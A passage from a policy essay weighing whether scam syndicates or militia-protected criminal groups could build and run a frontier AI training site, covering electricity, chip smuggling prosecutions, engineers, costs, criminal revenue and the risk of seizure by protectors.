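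A criminal group in Laos would have difficulty getting control of the power. Investors financed much of the country's capacity on the basis of long-term contracts with foreign buyers, mainly in Thailand, and some of the dams feed the Thai grid directly. Supplying a gigawatt to a haven would mean breaking contracts or building new plants. Laos itself has to import electricity in the dry season, when the rivers are low. A criminal group could bribe a local official to ignore a casino full of scammers, but only national leaders could redirect a dam's output, and they would have to answer to Thailand, their largest customer. Laos more than halved its supply to Tachileik within two days of Thailand's cut, which suggests that it gives its neighbors' wishes considerable weight.

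A group that only has protection in Laos couldn't count on getting a gigawatt of power, but one that partnered with the state might get it. That arrangement would look more like a strong haven than a weak one. Strong havens also include Russia, which has a far larger grid.

### What an outage does to a training run

A power failure in one part of a site usually halts the whole training run, because the remaining chips can't complete a training step without the missing ones. Even a voltage drop lasting a fraction of a second may cause servers to shut down to protect themselves. Pumps and chillers may stop too, and a chiller can take several minutes to restart. Chips in a rack that gives off 100 kilowatts can overheat before then unless they slow down or switch off.

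A training site can also cause problems for the grid. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results, so the site's demand can rise and fall by many megawatts within seconds. A large grid can absorb these swings more easily than a small one or a row of diesel generators. Batteries can smooth out the swings and keep the equipment running through a short interruption. Colossus 2 has a battery facility connected to its first building.

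Outages rarely destroy a training run, because developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and whatever else the software needs to resume training. After a failure, engineers load the latest checkpoint and repeat only the work done since it was saved.

Suppose a team saves a checkpoint every hour and needs an hour to restart. The team then loses an average of three and a half hours to a two-hour blackout: two without power, one restarting and half an hour repeating work. One blackout a day would waste about 15% of the team's time. Four a day would waste 14 hours out of 24, so a run that should take three months would take more than seven. Saving every ten minutes would help little, since it would reduce only the repeated work, from 30 minutes to five.

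A poor grid therefore makes a run slower and more expensive, but not impossible. The team could bridge the blackouts with generators, as data centers elsewhere do. According to Epoch AI, the plans for one data center in the project that includes New Carlisle include 238 emergency diesel generators. Emergency generators elsewhere run only occasionally, but with four two-hour blackouts a day, a gigawatt site would burn two million liters of diesel daily, or about 67 truckloads.

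### Could outsiders see the site?

A site of this size is hard to miss. OpenAI's Abilene site covers about 350 hectares, and around 3,000 people were working there in July 2025. The rows of chillers around its buildings are clearly visible in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes other signs, including very large halls, substations, gas turbines and long rows of backup generators. Commercial images at 50-centimeter resolution can show most of these signs.

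Analysts can use such images to estimate a site's power supply and check its builder's claims. At the first Colossus site, also in Memphis, one image showed a substation about the same size as another that could supply 150 megawatts, and the local utility's announcement confirmed that it would supply that much. In April 2025, photographs taken from an airplane showed 35 gas turbines there, though xAI had sought permits for only 15. The study also compared images of a 100-megawatt data center in the United Arab Emirates with its builder's press releases. The builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from that month showed that workers hadn't finished laying the foundations.

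In each of these cases, the analysts already knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists' study concludes that satellite images are better for following construction than for finding unknown sites, and they can't show which chips are inside a building or what the chips are doing. Estimates based on cooling equipment are also rough. For the first Colossus site, they ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published capacity was 300. Epoch AI says data centers below about 100 megawatts are harder to find. Its researchers also use building permits and company announcements, which a criminal group wouldn't publish.

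Electricity use can also reveal a large site. In Myanmar, engineers would notice one customer using a third of the country's usable power, and households would notice the longer blackouts. A small cluster doesn't stand out in this way, because many ordinary businesses use as much power. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips as well as monitoring data centers, and expect chip tracking to be more reliable. They were considering cheating by governments, which have far more resources than a gang for hiding a large site. But a gang's small clusters would also be hard to detect, including those that could run on the 20 megawatts Thailand cut off.

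Governments can know where a site is and still fail to close it. They knew about the scam centers at KK Park and Shwe Kokko long before Myanmar's soldiers moved in, and the scammers kept working. A gigawatt training site in a weak haven would be easier to stop from outside than the scam centers were, because a neighboring country could block its fuel or disconnect its power line without sending anyone across the border. Thailand tried both against the scam centers, but they kept running on only a few truckloads of diesel a day.

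## Could a criminal group obtain the chips and the engineers?

Anyone can buy diesel from hundreds of sellers, but only a handful of companies in the world design or make leading accelerators.

### Who makes the equipment

Nvidia designs most of the accelerators that AI developers use. AMD sells competing chips, and Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of these chips, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all the fast memory mounted beside them. Nvidia, Broadcom and a few others supply most of the networking equipment that connects the chips. A small group of companies, including Supermicro, Dell and Foxconn, assembles the liquid-cooled racks. The main alternative is Huawei, whose accelerators are less powerful and go mostly to buyers in China.

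*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) argues that governments can control hardware much more easily than algorithms or know-how, because hardware is physical and has a narrow, specialized supply chain. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips with uranium and says states should know where every high-end chip is, so that terrorist groups and small pariah states can't get them. The comparison is imperfect, because companies already own millions of these chips and use them in ordinary business. But a group that needs a very large number of chips still has to get them from this narrow supply chain.

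A one-gigawatt site would need several hundred thousand chips. Cooling and other overhead would leave 670 to 830 megawatts for the computers. Each H100 and its share of the server use 1.2 kilowatts, so that is enough power for about 560,000 to 690,000 H100s. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips uses around 130 kilowatts, so the same power would run 370,000 to 460,000 Blackwells, which would do considerably more computation. A frontier run at the low end of the power estimates would need about a third as many chips of either kind.

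### Parts and repairs

Chip failures are frequent when thousands of chips run at full load for weeks. In 2024, Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused about 30% of these stops and faulty GPU memory another 17%, while software bugs and network faults together caused about 21%.

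At that rate, faults would affect about 8% of a site's GPUs in a year, or nearly 50,000 at a site with 600,000. Some would only need a reset, but others would need repair or replacement. A buyer of smuggled chips couldn't call the vendor for help, as an ordinary customer would, because Nvidia provides no service or support for diverted systems, according to Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*.

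Nvidia has an interest in making smuggling look futile, but smuggled chips can be repaired without its help. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen, China, were repairing banned Nvidia chips, and that one could fix up to 500 a month. Handling 50,000 faults a year would take about eight workshops of that size. A group that only wanted to complete one training run could also leave broken chips idle. It would lose about 2% of its chips over three months, which it could cover with spares.

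Losing the vendor's help would probably hurt more at the beginning. Getting a new cluster of this size to work at all means tracking down bad cables, leaking coolant joints and switches with mismatched software. Large customers usually have the manufacturers' engineers on site to help. Without them, a criminal group would have to find people who had done the same work elsewhere.

### How many chips leak

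The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and court cases are the best public record of how many still get through. In the largest case, a March 2026 indictment accuses a co-founder of Supermicro and two others of conspiring to divert servers worth billions of dollars, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* puts the total at about $2.5 billion. One defendant pleaded guilty in October, and another is a fugitive. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and his trial was due to begin on November 2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Supermicro is not a defendant and denies knowing about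 the scheme.

Most of the cases list a dollar value but no chip count, so I estimate the counts roughly from a failed order described by Gerut. Three people allegedly tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million. If each server held the usual eight accelerators, the price was about $28,000 per accelerator. The table uses that price to estimate the number of chips in the other cases and compares them with a one-gigawatt site holding 600,000 H100s.

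| Case | Alleged value | Approximate number of chips | Share of a one-gigawatt site | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | $2.5 billion | 88,000 | 15% | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
| Earthmade Computer, California | Over $300 million | 11,000 | 2% | Owner charged in October 2026 |
| Order for 750 servers | $170 million | 6,000 | 1% | Order failed; three people charged in March 2026 |
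| Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million | 6,000 | 1% | Company and owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Front company in Tampa, Florida | Not given | 400 (counted by prosecutors) | Under 0.1% | Four people charged in November 2025 |

The estimate for Supermicro is probably too high because some of its servers held newer and more expensive chips. The Hao Global figure includes chips that the company only tried to export, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Two other men charged in that case have pleaded not guilty, The Wire China reported in March.

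The U.S. Department of Justice also charged two people in California in August 2025 over tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's B300, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. Punishment can be light. In June, a California court sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips, according to Clough's *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (2026).

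A still larger leak may have gone through Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and reportedly passed them on to data centers in unknown locations, probably including China (Tatlow, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security*). This is only an allegation so far, and U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the government was still investigating whether Megaspeed was a front (VOA, *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO as US probes alleged chip exports*).

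These numbers are evidence that chip controls alone would not keep havens out of frontier training. If the allegations are right, the Supermicro scheme involved several times as many chips as Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model. Even the Florida group's 400 A100s, an older chip, could exceed the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months.

### Who bought them

The known buyers were very different from scam syndicates. Hao Global sold its chips to Chinese businesses, according to the plea agreement cited by CyberScoop. Prosecutors say the buyers in the Earthmade case included the Chinese government. Tom's Hardware reports that the Supermicro servers went to Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, which denies receiving them. Buyers like these have data centers with power, cooling and staff, and can use the chips openly once they arrive, because the law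 the smugglers broke was American. They can also place large orders for years. A gang in a militia's territory would have to pay smugglers in advance and might have no data center in which to run the chips.

No scam or ransomware group is named as a buyer in these cases. But the cases are a poor sample for judging whether such groups buy chips, because American investigators have been concentrating on China. David Rybicki, a lawyer who defends companies in such cases, told Gerut that "anything with a China nexus" is the investigators' top priority. A gang that bought a few dozen accelerators in a country where the sale was legal might also never appear in a court record.

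The closest precedent for a scam group running computers on a large scale is bitcoin mining. In October 2025, U.S. prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, over scam compounds that used forced labor. They allege that he put some of the proceeds into large mining operations, including one in Laos. Prince Group denied wrongdoing. If the allegation is true, scam money has already paid for warehouses full of specialized chips in the region. But mining is much easier than training. Each machine works independently, so a broken one doesn't hold up the rest. The machines need only a slow internet connection, and the owner can switch them all off during a blackout. They are also legal to buy in most countries.

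It is hard to predict how a ban on frontier training would change chip smuggling. Scarcity would push prices up, and Greg Thomas, whose company monitors the gray market in chips, already says that "the money is just too good" for smugglers to resist. But smugglers can now disguise an order as one of the many legal sales to most of the world, and the draft agreement would end legal sales to anyone outside the coalition. China, the destination in all of these cases, would go from being the main market to being one of the two countries leading enforcement. Smugglers could probably still get a few hundred chips from the stock that companies already own, but getting 200,000 or more to one site would probably require help from a government.

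### What engineers do during a run

Engineers do much of the work before the training run starts. They collect trillions of words of text, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind to include. They train small models to work out settings for the large one, because trial and error at full scale would be too expensive. They also write or adapt the code that divides the model among the chips. That code has to get each partial result to the right chip on time, and bad scheduling can leave half the chips idle without an error message.

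During training, engineers watch for signs that the model has stopped learning properly. The measured error normally falls slowly, but it can suddenly jump, and sometimes it doesn't come back down. Google's engineers saw about 20 such jumps while training PaLM, a large model from 2022. Each time, they went back to a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next few hundred batches of text. DeepSeek reported no such rollbacks in training DeepSeek-V3, so the problem is avoidable, but its engineers had first tested their methods on smaller models.

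The engineers also have to deal with failures. Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly by hand only three times in those 54 days, because their software detected most faults and restarted the run automatically. The run made progress more than 90% of the time. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, reported in 2025 that it had reached 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs. A less prepared team has more trouble. When Meta's researchers trained an earlier model, OPT-175B, on 992 GPUs in 2021 and 2022, they restarted it manually at least 35 times in about two months and replaced more than 100 machines.

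Good recovery software becomes more important as the cluster grows. If faults occurred at the same rate per chip as in the Llama 3 run, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop unexpectedly about every half hour. A team that took an hour to restart it would make almost no progress. Much of the basic training code is free to download, including code from Nvidia and DeepSeek, but few people have made it work on 100,000 chips, and nearly all of them learned how at large companies.

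### How many people, and what they earn

More than 500 people contributed to Llama 3, according to Meta's paper. The DeepSeek-V3 report lists about 200 contributors, roughly 150 of whom worked on research and engineering. The OPT-175B paper has only 19 authors, but they could rely on the rest of Meta for data centers and support, and their model was far smaller than today's frontier models.

Conti had 87 employees at one count, a little over half as many as DeepSeek's technical team. They included programmers, testers and server administrators, and some of their skills would be useful at a training site. Someone who controls thousands of infected computers knows about networks and unreliable machines, and someone who reverse-engineers software could learn to find bugs in training code. But Conti's budget included nothing for machine-learning research or for running large groups of accelerators.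 Scam operations have far fewer relevant skills, since they mostly recruit people who can write persuasive messages in the victim's language.

Pay differs even more than skills do:

| Employer | Pay per person, per year |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $1.5 million in stock, on average |
| DeepSeek, advertised for researchers | Up to about $210,000 |
| Conti, 2021 | About $22,000, on average |
| Scam camp in Shan State, 2026 | About $11,000 promised |

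These figures aren't strictly comparable, since OpenAI's excludes salaries and DeepSeek's is the top of an advertised range. But they suggest that money wouldn't be the main obstacle. Paying 150 people would cost about $32 million a year at DeepSeek's top advertised rate and about $225 million at OpenAI's average. The largest syndicates could afford the first and perhaps the second.

Persuading the engineers to come would be harder. They can already earn these sums legally, in cities where they want to live. Working for a known criminal group could expose them to sanctions and arrest, and they might never leave the haven safely. Some could work remotely, as Conti's staff did, but a militia in Karen State can't protect an engineer in Singapore or Toronto from arrest. Like Conti, a gang could hide its true business from recruits, perhaps behind a fake AI company, although experienced engineers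 would probably ask who owned a cluster of 100,000 chips and where it was.

A ban would make recruitment easier by putting many of these people out of work. Governments faced a similar problem when the Soviet Union collapsed and left weapons scientists without pay. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a center in Moscow that funded civilian research by these scientists, partly to keep them from selling their knowledge abroad. AI engineers would have better options than those scientists did, since companies would still need people to run existing models and build software around them. But a criminal group would need only a few dozen experienced people who were angry or short of money, and those people could train others.

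### Could force replace pay?

The UN human rights office reported in 2023 that the trafficking victims held captive in Southeast Asian scam compounds included people with graduate degrees and professional experience. This raises the question of whether a gang could kidnap engineers and force them to train a model, or trick them into doing it.

Forced labor can produce advanced technology. In the late 1930s and 1940s, the Soviet secret police ran prison design bureaus, where the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and his colleagues developed the Tu-2 bomber. But a gang would not have the Soviet state's resources. The state had arrested much of an existing industry's talent, and it had factories, test pilots and free experts who could check the prisoners' work.

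The main difference from scamming is that training is harder to supervise. A boss can read a scammer's messages and count the money that comes in, but someone who doesn't understand training can't tell whether a run is going badly because the problem is difficult or because the engineer is stalling. A captive could also damage the model with a small change to the data or settings, and the effect might not show for weeks. Captives would need access to powerful computers and usually the internet, which would give them ways to call for help. Governments and employers would look hard for several dozen missing specialists from such a small profession.

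A criminal group might hold engineers more effectively through debt, threats to relatives and confiscated passports than by locking them in, especially if they had come willingly for high pay. These methods would mostly stop people from quitting, but they wouldn't produce a skilled team.

### Could AI do the engineers' work?

AI systems now write much of the code at leading laboratories, so a gang might need fewer engineers than DeepSeek did. Criminals have already used AI to make up for missing skills. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that someone in Britain had used its Claude model to build ransomware and had sold it for $400 to $1,200 a copy. The seller apparently could not write working malware without help.

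Ransomware is a small program that its author can test on one computer. Training code can work on eight chips and fail on 50,000, so a person or AI fixing it needs time on the large cluster and a way to tell whether the results are right. At the laboratories, AI systems work with code that already runs at scale, years of records from earlier runs, and experts who can catch mistakes. A gang would have similar AI systems but much less for them to work from. If the gang used a commercial model, the provider might also notice months of questions about a large, undeclared training run and close the account. Running an open-weight model on its own hardware would avoid that risk.

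The need for expert engineers is likely to weaken as a barrier faster than the need for chips. A capable AI system can explain unfamiliar errors, write recovery software and monitor a training run overnight, and each improvement in these systems reduces the number of experts a group has to recruit. Technicians would still have to replace cables, pumps and circuit boards, but a haven could hire them much more easily than researchers. A group that no longer needed 150 engineers would still need 200,000 or more accelerators, and AI would do little to help it get them.

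## Could a criminal group pay for a training site and keep it?

The accelerators would also make up most of the cost. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that an AI data center typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. About $30 billion of that is for computing equipment, and $14 billion is for everything else, including land, buildings, construction labor, and electrical and cooling systems. The full cost is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt when measured against a site's total power, which includes cooling. A 300-megawatt site, about the smallest that could host a frontier run in late 2026, would cost around $9 billion.

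Epoch AI also estimates that a large American cloud company pays $8.5 billion a year to own and run such a site, for each gigawatt of server power. The estimate spreads the price of the equipment and buildings over their useful lives and adds running costs such as electricity, staff and maintenance. The yearly cost is about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and about $7 billion if it lasts seven.

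Electricity is a much smaller expense, at about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total, using the price and average usage that Epoch AI assumes. If a haven's poor power supply forced the group to generate the same amount from diesel at $1 a liter, electricity would cost about $1.8 billion, raising the total yearly cost by around 14%. Free electricity could lower the total by only 7%.

### What criminals take in

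Ransomware groups could not afford either site. The Record reports that Chainalysis traced about $820 million in payments to them in 2025 and expects the total to reach $900 million as it identifies more. Even at $900 million a year, all the world's ransomware groups together would have to save all their revenue for ten years to buy the smaller site, and for 49 years to buy the larger. Their revenue isn't growing either. The groups claimed 50% more attacks in 2025 than the year before, but only 28% of victims paid, a record low.

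Victims can lose far more than attackers gain, because attackers don't receive the money lost to disruptions such as halted production. The ransomware attack on Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times the total payments Chainalysis traced from all ransomware victims that year.

In a scam, most of what the victim loses goes to criminals, so losses are a better guide to revenue. But the scam's operators have to share the money with launderers, recruiters, staff, landlords and protectors, and the authorities freeze some of it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint In Rem* (2025) in the Prince Group case cites lower estimates that measure the syndicates' revenue directly. The government filed the complaint to keep the bitcoin it had taken from the group's chairman, Chen Zhi.

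| Yearly estimate | What it measures | Amount | Share of a $44 billion site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware worldwide, 2025 | Payments to criminals | $0.8 billion | 2% |
| Scams run from Cambodia | Criminals' revenue | $12.5 billion to $19 billion | 28% to 43% |
| Scams run by Southeast Asian syndicates | Criminals' revenue | $50 billion to $75 billion | 114% to 170% |
| Scams by groups based in Southeast Asia, 2025 (UN) | Victims' losses | $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion | 201% to 259% |

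Even the revenue estimates may be too high. The prosecutors also cite a figure of more than 350,000 scam workers in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. If those workers brought in all the syndicates' revenue, each would have brought in roughly $140,000 to $210,000 a year. Vietnamese police estimate that the group in the Thanh Hoa hotel brought in about $47,000 per person at an annual rate. That is only about a third of the low end of that range, though one small group that had just changed countries may not be typical.

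Nobody has a reliable figure for profits. If operators kept 30% of revenue, the region's industry would make a profit of $15 billion to $22.5 billion a year and could buy the gigawatt site in two or three years. But the industry is made up of many competing groups that don't pool their money. At the same margin, a single syndicate would need $28 billion a year in revenue, more than the highest estimate for all of Cambodia, to cover the gigawatt site's yearly cost of $8.5 billion. For the 300-megawatt site, it would need about $6.5 billion a year, or a third to a half of the Cambodian industry's revenue.

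### The Prince Group fortune

One syndicate may have been that large. In October 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice sought the forfeiture of 127,271 bitcoin, worth about $15 billion at the time, which it said came from or was used in Chen's fraud and money laundering. Prosecutors allege that Prince Group built and ran at least ten scam compounds behind a conglomerate of more than 100 businesses in over 30 countries. That $15 billion would pay for a third of the gigawatt site, or all of the 300-megawatt site with $6 billion left over.

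But Chen probably never had $15 billion in bitcoin to spend. VnExpress' *Bí ẩn 127.000 Bitcoin giữa ông trùm Chen Zhi và chính phủ* reports that hackers took 127,272 bitcoin, then worth $3.5 billion, from Prince Group's mining business, LuBian, in two hours on December 29, 2020. Over the following years, Chen and his company sent the thieves about 1,500 messages offering a reward and got no reply. The number of stolen coins almost exactly matches the number the United States now holds. American prosecutors haven't explained how they got theirs, and a Chinese government agency accuses the United States of the hack. Whoever took the coins, most of their $15 billion value came from a rise in the price of bitcoin after Chen lost them.

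The coins' value has since fallen, to about $9 billion by March 2026 and about $7.9 billion at the late November price of $61,753 per coin shown in CoinLab's *US court forfeits $674K in crypto tied to investment scam* (2026). A court has yet to decide who owns them. Chen's lawyers say the government cannot connect them to any crime, and dozens of other parties also claim them. Davis+Gilbert's *Byteing Back* (2026) reports that the case is continuing even though Chen is now in China.

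Chen had also invested about $2 billion in real estate, according to Hankyung's *미국은 어떻게 '범죄왕'의 비트코인 21조를 압수했나*. With the coins, that comes to $5.5 billion, more than half the price of the 300-megawatt site, although he would have received less if he had sold everything quickly. So the richest known scam boss might have been able to pay for a small frontier site with a partner or a few more profitable years.

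The Chinese fraudster Zhimin Qian is another example of someone whose fortune grew mainly because bitcoin's price rose. She ran Ponzi schemes in China between 2014 and 2017, turned proceeds into bitcoin and fled to Myanmar, then moved to London. In late 2018, London police seized devices that gave access to more than 61,000 bitcoin. The bitcoin was worth about $5 billion in October 2026, according to The Block's *UK High Court rules Chinese law governs claims over $5 billion* (2026), but only around $400 million when police found the devices. Qian took her fortune across several borders, which she could not have done with a data center.

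### Why illegal businesses tend to stay small

Criminals also find it harder than legal companies to turn money into a large business. The economist Peter Reuter explained why in the National Institute of Justice's *The Organization of Illegal Markets* (1985). He and a colleague had studied illegal betting and loansharking in New York in the 1970s. They found many small businesses that often didn't last long, although officials had long described such markets as controlled by a single group.

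Reuter's explanation is that courts won't enforce an illegal business's contracts, police can seize its assets whenever they find them, and everyone involved risks arrest. Police will often let a junior member go in exchange for information about someone more important. A careful boss therefore deals directly with few people, tells them little, and keeps them in small groups that know nothing about each other. A heroin seller can manage this way, but it would be much harder for someone running an AI project, because all 150 engineers need to discuss the same training run.

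Reuter thought the lack of outside credit might be the most important limit. A lender can't trust an illegal firm's accounts, because no reputable auditor would check them, and an auditor who specialized in such firms would make an ideal informant. If the borrower stops paying, no court will help the lender recover the equipment. The loan is also in effect to one person, so the lender may lose everything if that person dies or goes to prison. Illegal businesses therefore have to fund their growth from their own profits. A heroin importer can do this quickly because one successful shipment may double his capital, but a training site earns nothing until someone has built it and completed a training run.

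Reuter added that the threat of seizure would weigh more on "high fixed capital industries". He spent little time on this point because the illegal trades he knew spent most of their money on people. Few industries, however, have more fixed capital than frontier training.

Reuter's theory predicts only that an illegal business will be smaller than a legal one in the same trade, and legal AI developers are so large that a much smaller competitor could still be big. He also described an exception that fits weak havens well. A police force with sole authority over a place can sell one criminal a monopoly and drive out the competition. He thought this had become rare in American cities, where federal, state and local agencies overlap, but it is much easier to arrange in territory that one militia controls.

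Reuter and Tonry (2020), in *Organized Crime*, still thought that most illegal markets don't produce large enterprises, but described how some groups overcome the obstacles by working with willing businesspeople, politicians and officials. Drug organizations in Brazil and Mexico reached understandings with corrupt police and armies. Major international banks have paid billions of dollars in fines for knowingly handling money from illegal markets.

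Prince Group, as prosecutors describe it, did nearly everything that should be difficult according to Reuter's theory. It had its own bank, and its legal companies could sign contracts and own property. But governments could also act against those companies. Hankyung reports that the United States and Britain sanctioned 146 people and companies connected with the group on the day prosecutors announced the charges. Under a ban, a legal front would also be less useful for a training site than for a hotel, because anyone lending billions of dollars for several hundred thousand chips would want to know what they were for.

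### The protector's side of the bargain

Even a group that paid in cash would depend on whoever controlled the land. Before construction starts, the group can compare offers from several militias and reject a bad one. Once the site is built, the militia protecting it can keep raising its fee until the group would rather abandon the site than pay. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Legitimate companies reduce the risk with long contracts and international arbitration, but neither would be much use against a militia.

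The group would struggle to get its chips past its protector, even though chips are easier to move than buildings. A one-gigawatt site would hold roughly 5,000 to 6,400 racks of Blackwell chips, with each rack weighing about 1.4 tonnes. At ten racks to a truck, removing them would take 500 to 640 truckloads, and the trucks would have to pass checkpoints run by the protector's men. Those men wouldn't need to know anything about AI to see that the cargo was valuable, and a ban would make it even more valuable.

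A protector that expects to stay in power can earn more from years of rent than from a single theft, which would also frighten off other tenants. That may be why scam compounds lasted so long on the KNA's land. But a training site would be far more tempting to rob. Suppose a militia charges $500 million a year to protect one. If it could seize the chips and sell them for $10 billion, a third of what they cost, it would get 20 years' rent at once.

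Protectors can also change their minds for political reasons. Prosecutors allege that Chen and his associates used political influence to shield their scams from China's Ministry of Public Security, and that Prince Group executives bribed officials for advance warning of raids. Cambodia made Chen a citizen in 2014, but in January 2026 it arrested him and sent him to China. The Ministry of Public Security then took custody of him, as The Bureau's *How a $15 Billion Fujian Scam Empire That Preyed on Americans* notes.

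### HavenCo

HavenCo, a computing business, came into conflict with the haven that hosted it. American entrepreneurs started the company in 2000 to run servers on Sealand for customers whose data was illegal or unwelcome elsewhere. Sealand is an antiaircraft platform that Britain built in the North Sea during the Second World War, seven miles off the coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, occupied it in the 1960s and declared it an independent principality. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*, by the legal scholar James Grimmelmann (2012), reconstructs what happened to the company.

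HavenCo's founders planned carefully for threats from foreign governments, with several network links in case Britain cut one and guards with heavy machine guns in case someone invaded. They worried much less about the Bates family. In their business plan, they called a breach of contract by Sealand unlikely because "once we will have taken occupation of his island, we will control Sealand."

HavenCo's founders had predicted that revenue could reach $65 million by the end of the third year, but the company attracted only about ten clients, most of them gambling sites. When the operator of its cable to England went bankrupt, HavenCo had to rely for two months on a satellite link about as fast as a good home connection. It also owed the Bates family large payments under a contract that had assumed quick profits. The family was seeking international recognition for Sealand and didn't want trouble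 with powerful countries. In 2002 the family turned down a plan to stream films from the platform.

Ryan Lackey, the last founder still working there, agreed that November to let Sealand take over the company and restructure its debts, while he would continue as a reseller. He handed over control of the servers. He later told a hacker conference that within days Sealand broke the agreement, locked him out and kept computers that belonged to him. He said Sealand had in effect nationalized HavenCo and owed him $220,000. Michael Bates, Roy's son, disputes this account and says he also put a lot of time and effort into HavenCo and got almost nothing back.

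HavenCo was already failing when Sealand took it over, so it is weak evidence that hosts seize successful businesses and better evidence of what happens after a dispute. Grimmelmann argues that HavenCo suffered from too little law, because its founders had rejected every outside authority that might have protected them from Sealand. The hosts gained little from the takeover. Almost everyone with technical knowledge had gone, and by 2006 HavenCo was running from London, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part II*. A sensible protector might therefore leave a training site's owners in place, but unlike HavenCo, the site would have a warehouse full of chips that the protector could sell.

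### Putting a price on the risk

If a group has a 25% chance each year of losing a $44 billion site to its protector, a rival or a foreign military strike, its expected loss in the first year is $11 billion. That is more than the $8.5 billion that Epoch AI estimates for owning and running a site in the United States. A scammer with a $4,000 office would lose only $4,000, even if losing the office were certain.

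The 25% figure is only an illustration, and the amount at stake falls as the chips age. But even a 1% chance would mean an expected loss of $440 million, more than half of what Chainalysis traced to all ransomware groups in 2025. Losing the site would ruin a syndicate that had put everything into it, whereas a large company with many sites could absorb the loss of one.

The risk also leaves the owners less time, on average, to recover their investment. If the equipment is useful for five years and nobody takes it, they have to earn $8.8 billion a year to recover $44 billion, before interest and running costs. With a 25% chance of losing the site at the end of each year, they can expect only about three years of use and would have to earn $14.4 billion a year.

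A group might avoid much of this risk by doing a single training run and leaving with the weights, which would be the most valuable thing on the site and would fit on a few hard drives. If it built as fast as xAI built Colossus 2 and then trained for three months, it would have to keep the site for about 19 months. At a 25% yearly risk of losing the site, it would have a 63% chance of lasting that long. But it would have paid for a whole site to train one model, and could recover only what the chips sold for. A legal developer can use the same equipment for several more runs and for serving customers.

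### Costly criminal plants that lasted

Some illegal industries, such as methamphetamine production in Myanmar's Shan State, have kept valuable plants running for years under armed protection. In early 2020 Myanmar's security forces raided laboratories around Kutkai, an area where a militia had been allied with the army, and seized about 193 million tablets and many tonnes of chemicals. Production recovered, and in 2024 police across East and Southeast Asia seized a record 236 tonnes of methamphetamine. The UN regards Shan State as the main source.

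Syria became the main producer of captagon, an illegal stimulant, during its civil war. Commanders and relatives of President Bashar al-Assad protected the trade and took a share of it. The World Bank estimated that the market was worth $1.9 billion to $5.6 billion a year between 2020 and 2023. After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, they found factories and warehouses full of pills and burned much of the stock.

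Drug plants survive partly because they are cheap compared with what they produce. Even at ten cents a tablet, the Kutkai seizure would have been worth $19 million. Pill presses and reaction vessels cost a small fraction of that, so owners can recover the cost of a laboratory within weeks and afford to lose it. They also sell each batch as they make it, whereas a training site would go well over a year without producing anything to sell.

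Assad's circle also profited directly from the captagon trade, so it had little reason to seize the factories. A group training a model could likewise give its protector a large share in it. This would reduce the danger of a hold-up but would tie the site to one ruler's survival. Drug makers can rebuild after a ruler falls if they still have chemists and customers, but few groups could pay for a second training site.

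Prince Group's bitcoin mining is a stronger counterexample. Its mining business, LuBian, was the world's sixth-largest, according to a Chinese government report cited by Hankyung. U.S. prosecutors say it had facilities in China and Iran. The analytics company Arkham estimates that LuBian had nearly 6% of the bitcoin network's computing power in May 2020. The network was using roughly seven gigawatts around then, so LuBian's share would have been about 400 megawatts, more than the smallest frontier site would need. Some of the machines may have belonged to other people who pooled their output with LuBian's, but a business controlled by a scam syndicate still appears to have operated computers on a scale relevant to frontier training.

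Mining avoided several problems that a training site would face. LuBian could spread its machines among many places and earn bitcoin every day without finding customers. New coins also have no history of earlier transactions, which makes mining useful for laundering. Mining was legal in many countries, so miners could move if a host country turned against them. After China banned mining in 2021, miners shipped huge numbers of machines abroad, and the network's computing power recovered within about six months. If a ban on training covered most of the world, an evicted operator would have far fewer places to take its chips.

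### How would the model earn back its cost?

A syndicate could use the model in its own scams, for example to write better messages or handle more victims at once. To cover a yearly cost of $8.5 billion, the model would have to raise revenue across Cambodia's whole scam industry by 45% to 68%, even if the extra revenue were all profit. Across the region's syndicates, a rise of 11% to 17% would be enough. An improvement of that size is conceivable, but it would have to be in addition to what scammers could already achieve with free open-weight models.

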